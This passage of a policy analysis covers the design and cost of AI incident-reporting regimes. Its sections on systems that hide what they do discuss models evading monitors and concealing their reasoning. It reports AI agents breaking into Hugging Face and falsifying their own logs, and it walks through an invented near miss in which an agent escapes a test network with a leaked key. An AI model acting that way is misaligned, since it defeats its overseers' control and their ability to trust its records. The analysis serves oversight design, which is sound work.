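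The most important trend under the transformative forecast, AI speeding up AI research, might not produce any incidents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR estimated progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for an AI system that could replace a company's human researchers earlier, to 2027.

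Faster research harms nobody directly and breaks no rule, so even perfect incident reports might never mention it. METR found out about it by going inside Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers catch up. As a result, outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions.

This objection shows that incident reporting can't warn of every danger, but reporting is still worth having for the dangers it can detect. The objection is much stronger against a government that relies on incident reports alone for warning.

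### Systems that hide what they do

A capable system might hide its behaviour from the people who are supposed to report it. The number of reports would then fall as the danger grew, and a regulator could wrongly conclude that the system had become safer.

One reply is that a system must be very good at hiding to leave no trace. If a model tries something forbidden 1,000 times and conceals 99% of its attempts, people should still discover about ten. Earlier, weaker models will presumably be worse at hiding, so their attempts would give excellent early warning, provided that the law requires companies to report them.

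But this reply depends on the system making many attempts. A system with a 99% chance of hiding what it does has only a 1% chance of being discovered if it waits for one good opportunity. A developer could also make bad behaviour harder to detect by training a model until the monitors stop finding any, because that may teach the model to avoid the monitors. If a model can plan without writing down its reasoning, investigators also have less to read.

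A regulator can at least check how well a company's monitoring works by having testers plant realistic incidents in its logs without telling the monitoring team. If they plant 50 and the team finds 40, the team catches about 80% of incidents of that kind. A drop in real reports would be encouraging if the team was still finding 80% of the planted incidents, but worrying if it was finding only 30%. An important limit is that testers can only plant behaviour they can imagine. A system might also recognise the test.

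Companies should also report what they changed after each incident. If a behaviour disappeared after they repaired a broken barrier, the repair probably explains it. But if they trained the model on the monitor's verdicts, a regulator should want evidence from a different monitor, because the model may have learned to avoid detection by the first one.

### Warnings that people explain away

In 2000, four years before Merck withdrew Vioxx, a published trial found that heart attacks were about four times as common among patients taking the drug as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. That explanation was possible, and it allowed Merck to keep selling Vioxx while the question remained open.

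AI incidents will usually have an innocent explanation, such as a badly designed test or an agent that followed its instructions too literally. People who already disagree about AI could therefore read the same report and each become more confident in their own view.

They can reduce this problem by stating beforehand what they expect. Suppose one analyst predicts that 5% of agents that get past a first control will also get past the second, and another predicts 30%. Over the next year, 20 agents get past the first control and 5 of them also get past the second. If the cases are independent, this result is about 80 times more likely under the 30% prediction. The first analyst can still object that the 20 cases were unusual, but can't easily claim to have expected the result.

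Money and staff time matter as well as psychology. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, followed two nuclear power facilities over several years and concluded that organisations neglect apparent warnings partly because resources are limited. They can drift towards disaster unless they keep enough in reserve to learn from unusual events. An AI regulator whose staff spend every day processing routine complaints will probably neglect warnings too. It needs a few people whose job is to read unusual reports, with no queue to clear.

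Finding those reports is feasible even if most alarms are false. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 5 are precursors. Its first reviewers keep 90% of the precursors and wrongly keep 5% of everything else. They pass on about 54 reports, of which only one in 12 is a precursor. A small expert team could study 54 reports carefully, but its members would have to accept that most of their investigations would find no precursor. If they expected most to succeed, they would soon start dismissing odd reports.

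### What the report form should ask

A form designed for ordinary failures typically has a menu of harms and a menu of causes. Menus make known problems easy to count, but they can't list unknown ones, so an engineer who sees something unfamiliar will choose "other" or the nearest wrong category. Every form should include a free-text field, and someone should read the accounts as well as the totals. Software can group similar descriptions from different companies, which would help an analyst notice when engineers have described the same odd behaviour in different words.

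Unexpected behaviour should be a reason to report, at least for frontier developers. The NRC's open criterion is a precedent, although it applies to the experts who sort reports and not to the plants that file them. A legal duty to report anything unexpected would be too vague to enforce. A developer could instead write down, before a training run or a release, what its model should be unable or unwilling to do. It would then have to report when one of these expectations proved wrong, whether or not anyone was hurt. In late May 2026, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI staff saw an agent using an unauthorised message board. That would have been an obvious candidate for a report, and possibly a warning of something larger.

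Britain's system for reporting drug reactions offers a way to limit the number of reports. It asks doctors to report every suspected reaction to certain newer medicines, marked with a black triangle, but only serious reactions to most established ones. AI rules could require reports of even minor surprises during the first few months of a new model's use, including internal use, and only of serious surprises after that.

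Incident reports also need to be linked to capability tests. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report evidence of dangerous capabilities and the results of safety evaluations alongside incidents and near misses. The paper observes that existing incident databases mainly cover tangible harm from deployed systems and contain comparatively little about catastrophic risks. Test results would cover some dangers that have not yet caused an incident, and testers would learn from incidents what they had failed to measure.

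If an agent breaks out of a test environment but gives up because it can't find a password, evaluators should use the report to build a safe version of the situation and test each new model in it. If a later model finds the password, the regulator should raise the near miss's score, because it has become more serious even without a new incident. At the current pace of AI progress, a near miss that stopped because the task was too long for the agent would need to be reassessed within months.

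## Counting and limiting the cost of reporting

Requiring reports of near misses and unexpected behaviour makes a warning more likely, but somebody has to write and read the extra reports. Supporters of reporting often treat that work as minor. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, that reporting may cost less than other ways of measuring and reducing AI risk. They reason that a company pays only when an adverse event occurs, while the government mostly waits for reports to arrive. CISA's estimate for its proposed cyber incident rule casts doubt on both points.

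### What a national reporting rule costs

CISA expected its rule to cover 316,244 organisations, which would file about 210,500 reports from 2026 to 2033. It estimated the total cost from 2023 to 2033 at $2.6bn, before discounting.

| Cost | 2023–2033 |
|---|---|
| Organisations outside the rule checking whether it covers them | $432m |
| Covered organisations learning the rule and keeping up with it | $624m |
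| Keeping records of incidents | $306m |
| Filling in reports | $79m |
| Help-desk calls and enforcement | $4m |
| Government staff and technology | $1,175m |

Filling in reports accounts for only 3% of the total cost. Nearly three quarters of industry's share is spent reading the rule, which companies have to do even if they never have an incident. CISA assumed that 12.9 million organisations would each spend about 17 minutes finding out that the rule didn't apply to them. Wording that cut this to five minutes would save about $300m, nearly four times as much as a form that took no time to complete.

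The government would spend $115.9m a year once the system was running. That is about $4,400 per report, compared with about $375 for a company to fill one in. The government's spending also covers analysing trends, warning other organisations and helping victims. CISA said it would incur much of the technology cost however many organisations the rule covered.

These are forecasts, and CISA's low and high estimates of the number of reports differ more than fivefold. While the final rule awaits White House approval, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, according to Mascellino. Companies complained that the proposal would flood CISA with low-impact reports and duplicate other duties, according to the legal alert *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The final version may be cheaper, since the national cyber director says "a lot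 of attention" went into fitting it to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

### What carries over to AI

The cost of learning a new rule and the government's fixed costs should carry over well to AI. Detection is different because a ransomware gang tells its victims about the attack to get money, but nobody tells a developer when an agent gets past a restriction. CISA's estimate leaves out the cost of detecting incidents. Automated monitors can't do all the detection for AI. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. But a careful developer would pay for monitoring anyway, so only the extra monitoring that a reporting law causes should count as a cost of the law.

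Documentation could also cost far more than CISA's estimate of six hours of clerical work per submission and $1,000 a year to store the records. Storing an agent's logs may be just as cheap, but understanding them costs more. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack used roughly $400,000 worth of AI, mostly to read and analyse records.

When the definition of a reportable event is vague, companies also pay lawyers to decide whether an event qualifies. If the review takes 40 hours at $500 an hour (invented figures), it costs $20,000, over 50 times as much as filling in CISA's form. The company pays for the review even if the event turns out not to be reportable.

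The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated compliance costs of about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system. The figure covers duties such as documentation and human oversight, so it doesn't measure the cost of incident reporting.

Aviation's confidential reporting system suggests that reading reports can be very cheap. The system received 106,087 reports in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and two analysts screen each one within five working days. They merge reports of the same event and choose some for full analysis. Fewer than 20% enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. An older Aviation Week article, *IMPROVING ASRS*, put the cost to the FAA at less than $2m a year. InvestigateWest once described a team of about ten part-time experts whose funding had been flat since 1997. Even if the system cost ten times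 Aviation Week's figure, that would be less than $190 for each report it received in 2023.

An AI authority shouldn't budget on that basis. A pilot can describe a confusing runway sign in a paragraph, and a retired pilot can judge the danger in minutes. Judging an AI agent's behaviour may require its logs, its instructions and knowledge of how its developer trained it. NASA also leaves others to fix the problems reported to it, whereas a regulator that receives reports of a loss of control would have to act on them.

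### From 10,000 reports to 100,000

Suppose an AI authority receives 10,000 reports of harm events a year and an analyst spends two hours on each. That takes 20,000 hours, or about 12 analysts working 1,700 hours a year. If including near misses raises the total to 100,000 reports, the authority needs about 118 analysts. At an invented $150,000 per analyst, the annual cost rises from $1.8m to $17.6m.

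If the authority doesn't hire more analysts, the queue grows quickly. Twelve analysts who can process 10,000 reports a year will be about ten weeks behind after a year if they receive 12,000, and nine years behind if they receive 100,000.

Heavy penalties for failing to report can make this worse, because a company that is unsure whether to report will do so to protect itself. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this problem for money laundering in 2011 and found that excessive fines could lead banks to report so many transactions that investigators could no longer pick out the suspicious ones.

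The authority can still read every harm report in full and find a cheaper way to handle the 90,000 near misses.

| Handling of near misses | Total analysts | What the authority could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read each one for two hours | 118 | Little, if it can hire and train the staff |
| Two analysts skim each one for six minutes, then one reads 10% in full | 33 | Dangers that a quick reading doesn't reveal |
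| Read a random 10% in full | 22 | Most rare events |
| Software sorts them into 9,000 batches, and an analyst spends two hours on each | 22 | An odd report in a batch of ordinary ones |
| Software ranks them, and analysts read the top 10% | 22 | Dangers unlike those the software learned from |

Random sampling works well for common faults. If 500 reports describe the same fault, a 10% sample will include about 50 of them, enough to see the pattern and estimate its frequency. But if only three reports describe a new danger, an analyst has a 27% chance of reading at least one. Sampling therefore suits the normal-technology forecast much better than the transformative one.

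Ranking should find more of the rare dangers, but its failures are hard to detect. Suppose the software wrongly discards ten important reports among 81,000. Reading a random 1% of the discarded reports would occupy about one more analyst and have only a 10% chance of finding any of the ten. The authority would learn more by giving the software disguised versions of past reports that proved important and counting how many it passes on.

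Skimming every near-miss report is probably the best compromise. It adds about $3m a year to the cost of handling harm reports alone, while reading every near-miss report in full adds about $16m. Someone who expects AI to stay a normal technology could accept $3m much more easily for a warning that may never be needed. The earlier net-value example left out the cost of handling near-miss reports.

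### A few developers or thousands of deployers

Suppose ten frontier developers each spend an extra $2m a year on monitoring, legal review and reports, or $20m in total. For a company above the states' $500m revenue threshold, $2m is less than 0.4% of revenue. It would be a larger share for smaller frontier developers, which is a reason to give them fewer duties.

If deployers, the organisations that use AI in their own work, had to report incidents, all of them would have to learn the rule, though most may never have anything to report. If learning it takes as long as CISA assumed for its own proposal, each deployer would spend 13 hours, or about $1,600. For 100,000 deployers, that comes to $159m before anyone files a report. About 98% of the organisations covered by CISA's proposal were small, according to figures in CRN's *Nearly 311,000 'Small Entities' Covered By Proposed Cyberattack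 Reporting Rules*.

Bommasani and colleagues, like Gailmard and colleagues, would start with a narrow set of harms and use existing regulators, so deployers would have much less to read. A hospital that already reports faulty devices could answer a few extra questions about AI on the same form, while a small shop with a chatbot would not have to report.

### Making reports cheaper

The people who understand an incident well enough to report it are often the ones who have to contain it. A short first notice lets them get back to containing it. The notice could state what happened, when, who is affected, whether the danger continues and whom to call. CISA would let companies answer "unknown at this time" to some questions, and it expected a first report to take three hours and a supplementary one 7.5 hours, so most of the writing can wait until after the emergency.

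*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that deadlines that assume a finished analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. The Forum's members, who include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, would benefit from easier deadlines. But the concern is reasonable, because OpenAI's first public account of the Hugging Face attack got the agents' motive wrong. It supports later deadlines for full reports but is only a weak reason to delay the first notice.

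Periodic summaries save more time. A developer with 1,000 minor near misses a year would spend 3,000 hours on separate three-hour reports, but only 160 hours on four 40-hour summaries. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for models that aren't public, partly because, as METR has argued, they avoid assessments rushed to meet a release date. But summaries can delay reporting by up to three months, and they let the company choose which events to describe. The authority can limit selective reporting by requiring the company to keep the individual records and asking for a random sample of them.

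A single form that several authorities accept would reduce duplication. One break-in by an AI agent could require reports to California, New York, two offices in Illinois and the EU's AI Office. As a rough guide to the time saved, CISA puts a joint report on an incident and a ransom payment at 4.25 hours, compared with six hours for two separate reports. It also proposed exempting organisations from reporting if they had already given substantially similar information to another federal agency and the two agencies had an agreement to share it.

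Existing AI incident forms collect different information. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's draft template focuses on identifying the product, down to its batch number, while the OECD's framework covers more about how people were using the system and how autonomously it acted. Even the Commission's "end date" is ambiguous, since it could mean when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped. A shared form could have a common set of questions, plus a page of extra questions for each authority.

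Harmonised definitions would probably save more than a harmonised form, because with only a shared form, lawyers would still have to apply each definition separately. But copying a bad definition also copies its faults, such as the gap for stolen models that all three state laws share.

Confidentiality makes reporting less risky for developers by protecting trade secrets and security details. CISA proposed exempting reports from freedom-of-information requests and barring their use as evidence in court. A collection of reports explaining how AI agents escaped would also attract thieves. An authority could therefore leave the most dangerous technical details with the developer until the weakness is fixed, as long as it can inspect them there.

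Outsiders can't check secret reports or learn from them. NASA even destroys the original reports after removing identifying details. This protects pilots well, but it would be a mistake for AI, because analysts may need to reassess an old near miss when a more capable model appears.

### The incentive not to look

Making reports cheaper to file doesn't help if a company avoids looking for faults to report. Suppose a test costs $1m and has a 10% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise cost the company $30m. The test is worth running because it saves an expected $3m. But if finding the fault also means filing a report that leads to $25m of losses, the expected cost of running the test rises to $3.5m, and the company would save money by skipping it.

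Arnold and Llerena describe this danger for duties that apply only when a company does a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company can skip it or do it badly. The states' confidential summaries of internal-use risk have some of this weakness, because a developer that assesses less has less to summarise.

The most direct remedy is to require a minimum set of tests, so that skipping any of them is a violation. Reducing what a report costs the company also works. In the example, if confidentiality cuts the losses from reporting to $5m, the test is once again worth running. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine reports, so that no company suffers for testing more thoroughly than a competitor.

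Bommasani and colleagues raise the possibility of exempting developers from some mandatory reports if they test a model thoroughly before release and publish a summary. This would reward testing, but it would also lose some reports of incidents after release, which are valuable because they show what the tests missed. Giving these developers a shorter form or a longer deadline would be a safer reward.

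The same problem can arise when companies share information with each other. If mentioning a weakness at an industry meeting triggered a formal report, as the Frontier Model Forum fears, engineers would say less. The law can avoid this by basing the duty to report on the event itself, whether or not anyone has discussed it.

### Cheap for whom?

Whether reporting costs little enough to pay off under both forecasts depends mainly on who has to report. The invented regime prevents $50m of everyday harm a year and, under the transformative forecast, another $150m of expected catastrophe losses. If it cost as much as CISA's rule, about $245m a year, it would cost more than it saves under both forecasts.

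A regime for ten frontier developers might cost $30m a year, with $20m falling on the developers and $10m on the authority. It could keep most of the warnings' $150m value. But if it prevented only a fifth of the everyday harm, because deployers can see the rest and developers can't, it would lose $20m a year under the normal-technology forecast, so it would not be a no-regret policy despite its low cost.

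Adding 5,000 large deployers at $5,000 each would cost another $25m. To cover that, their reports would have to prevent 1.25% of the example's $2bn of repeat harm, which seems achievable if somebody acts on the reports. Extending the same duty to a million small businesses would cost $5bn, more than all the repeat harm in the example.

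## Investigating reports, spreading the lessons and revising the rules

In the invented regime, people act on 10% of the warnings they receive. If they acted on 20%, the warnings would be worth $300m a year under the transformative forecast instead of $150m, with no extra reports. The everyday savings also depend on follow-up. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, argues that reporting rules without enforcement get incidents documented faster but don't prevent them.

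### One near miss, from the first alert to the last check

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model overnight on programming tasks. One agent can't download software it needs. It finds an access key that someone left in a configuration file, uses the key to get out of the test network, and starts copying files to an outside storage account. The upload fails because it hits a size limit that the company set years ago to save money. Nobody outside the company loses anything.

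| When | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | On-call engineer | Pauses the run, cancels the key and copies the logs to storage that the agents can't reach |
| Within 72 hours | Developer | Sends the regulator a short first report and a list of the evidence it has kept |
| Next working day | Regulator's triage officer | Ranks the event as serious, because two controls failed and nobody had designed the third to stop an agent |
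| Day 7 | Regulator | Warns other developers about keys in configuration files, without naming the company |
| Day 30 | Outside investigators | Give an interim account of the cause |
| Day 45 | Developer | Submits a repair plan with a person and a date for each item |
| Before similar tests restart | Developer | Shows the regulator that the new barriers hold |
| Day 90 | Regulator's inspector | Recreates the situation safely to test the repair |
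| Day 120 | Regulator | Publishes the lesson, then closes the case or orders more work |

The warning goes out three weeks before anyone has a full account of the cause, and it may turn out to be partly wrong. But if it were delayed, other companies would be running more capable agents behind the same weak barrier, because at METR's estimated pace the length of tasks that agents can complete roughly doubles over 120 days.

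Under the voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, developers should verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. This check is easy to skip when a test is behind schedule. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests four days before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

An everyday harm, such as a loan model that wrongly rejects applicants, needs the same steps at a different scale. The triage officer would look for a cluster of similar complaints, and the warning would need to reach every bank that uses the model. The final check would measure the rate of wrongful rejections. That check matters because many hospitals changed their procedures after incidents without showing that patients did better.

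### Keeping the evidence

Investigators need both technical and organisational records, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The technical records show what the agent did, what instructions it had and which permissions it held. The organisational records show who approved the test, which safeguards the company thought it had, and how staff passed concerns upwards. In the invented case, investigators could learn from the logs that the agent used the key, but they would need the organisational records to find out why the key was there.

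The network logs might not even identify the agent. If 50 agents could read the file containing a key, any of them could have used it. Giving each agent its own credentials would be a simple first step towards the better attribution that GovAI wants. Sidhu and colleagues add that current agents' memory systems may not support this kind of tracing well.

Companies also need to protect the records from the agents, since some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified entries in their own records. Hoefer notes that the federal practices call for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and an after-action report.

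Staff can accidentally destroy evidence when they repair a system. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act forbids providers from altering a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the cause, unless they tell the authorities first. A rule for frontier developers could let them contain a system immediately in an emergency but require them to save a copy of the model and its settings before any retraining.

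Keeping logs for a long time is harder to justify when they contain customers' conversations, because removing names doesn't always prevent someone from identifying a person. A regulator could require developers to keep complete records of internal tests for, say, two years, but customer data only when it relates to a reported incident.

### Investigation and repair

GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU's rules don't require any outside investigation, and OpenAI was able to negotiate the scope of the one it invited. A law could require every investigation to cover at least how the safeguards failed, what earlier signs staff saw, and whether the planned repairs address the cause. It could also let the regulator choose the investigators and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers, so that they don't depend on the company they're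 investigating for future work.

Independent investigations are too expensive to run for every near miss. A reasonable threshold would be that an agent got past two controls or reached an outsider's systems. The invented event meets that threshold. A near miss in which the first control stopped the agent would not, unless similar ones kept happening.

GovAI also recommends that developers plan how to fix failures and that someone follow up. Testing a repair can take many runs. If the agent took the escape route in 2% of runs before the repair, 50 clean runs afterwards would be weak evidence that the repair worked, because there would be a 36% chance of seeing no escapes even if it had changed nothing. The inspector would need about 150 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. Someone should also repeat the test on the next model, which may find a route that the old one missed.

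### Who should receive the reports

A regulator's power to order a repair is valuable whether AI stays a normal technology or becomes transformative, and NHTSA already has this power for cars. But companies are careful about what they tell an authority that can punish them, and few regulators can interpret an AI agent's logs.

Governments have put much of their technical expertise in AI safety institutes, which can test models before release mostly because developers let them. The Future Society's participants feared that giving the institutes enforcement powers would damage their relationships with developers. They also found few formal links between the institutes and regulators, so the people who understand an incident report often can't act on it.

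An independent board separates finding the cause of an accident from assigning blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence about a plane crash but can't fine anyone or order a repair, and US law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Its full investigations often take a year or more. AI changes too fast to wait that long, so an AI board would have to issue interim recommendations within weeks.

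A board also needs legal independence. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 to study major cyberattacks, had no power to compel evidence. In January 2025 the government dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telecoms companies.

Industry bodies can be strict. After Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, circulates lessons and gives confidential ratings that can affect insurance costs. The companies had good reason to cooperate, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and they seldom competed for customers. AI developers also risk a public backlash from one another's accidents, but they compete intensely. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton,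 may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

| Recipient | Can order a repair | Main reason for candour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Yes | Penalties for silence | Companies fear it, and it may lack expertise |
| Technical agency | No | No punishment follows | Companies can ignore its advice |
| Investigation board | No | Its conclusions stay out of damages suits | Slow, and too costly for most events |
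| Industry body | Only through membership rules | Members benefit from one another's lessons | Outsiders can't check its work |

The regulator should probably receive mandatory reports and be required to share them with the technical agency within a day. The board would investigate the few cases a year that meet its threshold. Sector regulators, such as those for medical devices, can handle most cases of everyday harm, with help from the technical agency when a fault originates in a general-purpose model.

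### Sharing among companies

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. Their agreement, signed in March 2025, covers models' weaknesses and dangerous capabilities, as well as threats from people trying to steal or manipulate the models. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or preparing for incidents.

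The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't describe them. It argues that voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better than mandatory reporting, whereas GovAI wants the mandatory regime to cover them. Who is right depends on whether companies would voluntarily share their most embarrassing near misses, and the 2026 cases give some reason to doubt that they would. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been in the agreement for over a year, yet Anthropic searched its records for break-ins only after OpenAI's public announcement.

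The agreement may also cover only part of the hypothetical near miss. The agent's behaviour might count as a dangerous capability, but a key in a configuration file is a weakness in the company's computers, not in the model. The pilot also does not include xAI or Nvidia, which signed the White House accord, whereas a regulator can warn companies that are not part of the pilot.

Competition law may make companies nervous about cooperating. The Future Society suggests legal protection for sharing safety information, and trusted intermediaries that combine reports and remove names. Such an intermediary could send a warning on day 7 without revealing whose agent escaped.

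### Publication and secrecy

Publishing reports helps most when many people need the lesson. If thousands of employers use a faulty hiring system, no private mailing list will reach them all, and rejected applicants have a right to know. This favours openness if AI stays a normal technology. Publishing also lets researchers test the official explanation, which matters when a company's first account is wrong.

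The case for secrecy is stronger if AI becomes transformative. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help attackers. Developers might also train future models on it and unintentionally teach them how monitoring works. But secrecy can hide failures from the people who would demand a response, and if only a government knows about a danger, it may decide to do nothing.

These aims conflict less if different facts come out at different times. Companies that can repair the weakness should get the technical details first. The public could get a plain summary within 120 days, including how the event ended and whether the repair passed its test. The remaining details could follow once they are harmless. Officials who want to withhold details for longer should have to justify this to a body outside the agency, such as a legislative committee.

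Voluntary publication can't replace this. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that OpenAI disclosed six more worrying incidents alongside its new reporting framework in September. The disclosure was useful, but OpenAI chose what to include.

### Taking an incident to other countries

A model trained in one country can fail in another and harm people in a third, leaving each government with part of the evidence. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose a common test for deciding when national handling isn't enough. It ends in one of three results: escalation, which mobilises an international response; an alert, which offers information or help; or no action. The test has eight criteria:

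1. **Cause.** Was AI a cause? Uncertain cases stay in while someone checks.
2. **Scope.** Do the rules cover this use? The proposal excludes no sector, including the military.
3. **Immediate triggers.** Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Have dangerous model weights left the developer's control without confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to intervene in a system, correct it or shut it down? Any "yes" means escalation, even if nobody has suffered harm.
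4. **Pattern.** Does the event share a cause with another recent one? If so, officials add the harms together.
5. **Severity.** Has the harm reached either of the top two levels on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. **Spread.** Has harm crossed borders, or does containing it require action abroad?
7. **Irreversibility.** Will permanent damage have consequences in other countries?
8. **Near miss.** Did the event reveal a weakness that others may share? If so, send an alert.

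The immediate triggers resemble the rule that countries must tell the World Health Organization about any case of smallpox. They would also close the gap in American state laws on stolen model weights.

In the invented near miss, the developer shut the agent down and lost no weights. The event would not meet any of the first seven criteria, but it would trigger an alert under the eighth. An alert seems right, since developers in other countries may have left keys in the same place.

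Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. One escalation concerned the chatbot Grok, whose users created about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak. A single image might not have reached the threshold, but the total did. In another case, a Russian propaganda network had seeded chatbots' training data with false stories. Intelligence analysts, journalists and auditors identified the network, but no AI developer's systems had shown any sign of it, so even perfect reporting by developers would not have revealed it.

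The proposal groups events that occur within about 30 days if they have the same technical cause, 60 if they happen in similar settings, and 90 if different models behave similarly. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false police tip, so these periods should run from discovery. Read literally, the sixth criterion requires escalating any harm confirmed in two countries, however minor, which could mean daily escalations of ordinary faults in products sold worldwide. Gomez and colleagues leave open which institutions would receive an escalated case and what powers they would have.

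### Changing the duties as evidence arrives

A law based on one forecast may stay in force after the evidence no longer supports that forecast. Rule-making powers help because an agency can change technical definitions faster than a legislature can. The European Commission, for instance, can amend the computing threshold for models with systemic risk. Scheduled reviews ensure that someone checks the rules even when nothing dramatic has happened. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", though only the legislature can change the law.

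Annual reviews are too slow if AI research is accelerating sharply, so legislators can agree in advance what evidence would widen or narrow reporting duties. Sarma and colleagues advised against automatic responses. One compromise is to let a change take effect after 60 days unless the regulator publishes reasons for refusing it. An unwise change to these duties is also easier to reverse than an unwise ban on a model.

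| Evidence | Default change | Forecast it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessors find research at a developer moving at three times its historical rate, mostly because of AI | Summaries of internal-use risk become monthly instead of quarterly | Transformative |
| Of the year's first 20 agents that get past one control, at least 4 also get past the next | Each near miss of that kind needs a report within 72 hours | Transformative, though poor security could also explain it |
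| In 60 consecutive cases involving recent models, no agent gets past the second control, and companies catch at least 80% of planted incidents | Near misses of that kind move to periodic totals | Normal-technology |

The first trigger could be close to firing, since METR's plausible range for Anthropic in October went up to three times the historical rate. The second has a reasonable error rate. It would fire by mistake 1.6% of the time if 5% of agents that beat one control also beat the next, and it would fire 89% of the time if the true figure were 30%. The third sets a demanding standard for relaxing the rules, because if the true rate were 5% or more, 60 clean cases would occur less than 5% of the time.

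Other evidence could favour the normal-technology forecast, such as research speeding up for a year and then levelling off, or repairs for one generation of models still working on the next. The number of reports alone would be poor evidence for either forecast.

Developers hold most of the data for the first trigger. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the US government more information about AI's role in building new models. If a company withholds the figures, the regulator should treat the trigger as met. Otherwise, a company could avoid the extra duties by withholding data.

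### Will temporary duties ever end?

History supports critics who warn that emergency rules tend to become permanent. The US Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. An agency that has hired staff to read incident reports will rarely volunteer that it no longer needs the reports.

Widened duties should therefore expire after 12 months unless the regulator shows, with examples, what it learned from the extra reports. The core duties and the protections for reporters should not expire with them. A company deciding whether to report a near miss needs to know that its protection will still exist next year. In autumn 2025, an American law protecting companies that shared information about cyber threats lapsed for about six weeks because Congress hadn't renewed it.

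Temporary relief for companies can become permanent too. In November 2026, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the White House task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. A month earlier, it had threatened unspecified consequences for companies that did not report. Officials may extend the relief, but they should first have to show that it produced reports they would not otherwise have received.

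### Can the agencies act?

At the federal level in the US, the answer so far is mostly no. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its recommendations are due in early 2027 and will reportedly cover how companies report incidents and how the federal government responds (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*). NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities as future work.

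Three bills in Congress would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. The task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Those auditors could check repairs, although the companies will choose and presumably pay them.

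The Frontier Model Forum is right that a mandate to report doesn't create the capacity to respond. But a new agency doesn't need every skill at the start. Ordering a company to preserve its logs, asking for a repair plan and noticing a missed deadline take legal authority and persistence more than technical expertise. Experts on loan from a safety institute could judge whether a repair works. The agency could also run the invented near miss as a drill and time each step to see whether the day-7 warning is realistic before a real case depends on it.

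Agencies' lack of skill is a bigger problem if AI becomes transformative, because there may be little time to learn. If AI stays normal, regulators that already understand cars or medical devices can add AI expertise gradually, and a badly handled report will usually lead to another preventable injury. If AI becomes transformative, an agency could misread the only precursor to a catastrophe and have no other chance to prevent it. Governments should therefore start by building the small team that handles frontier AI reports, even if everyday AI harms are far more common.
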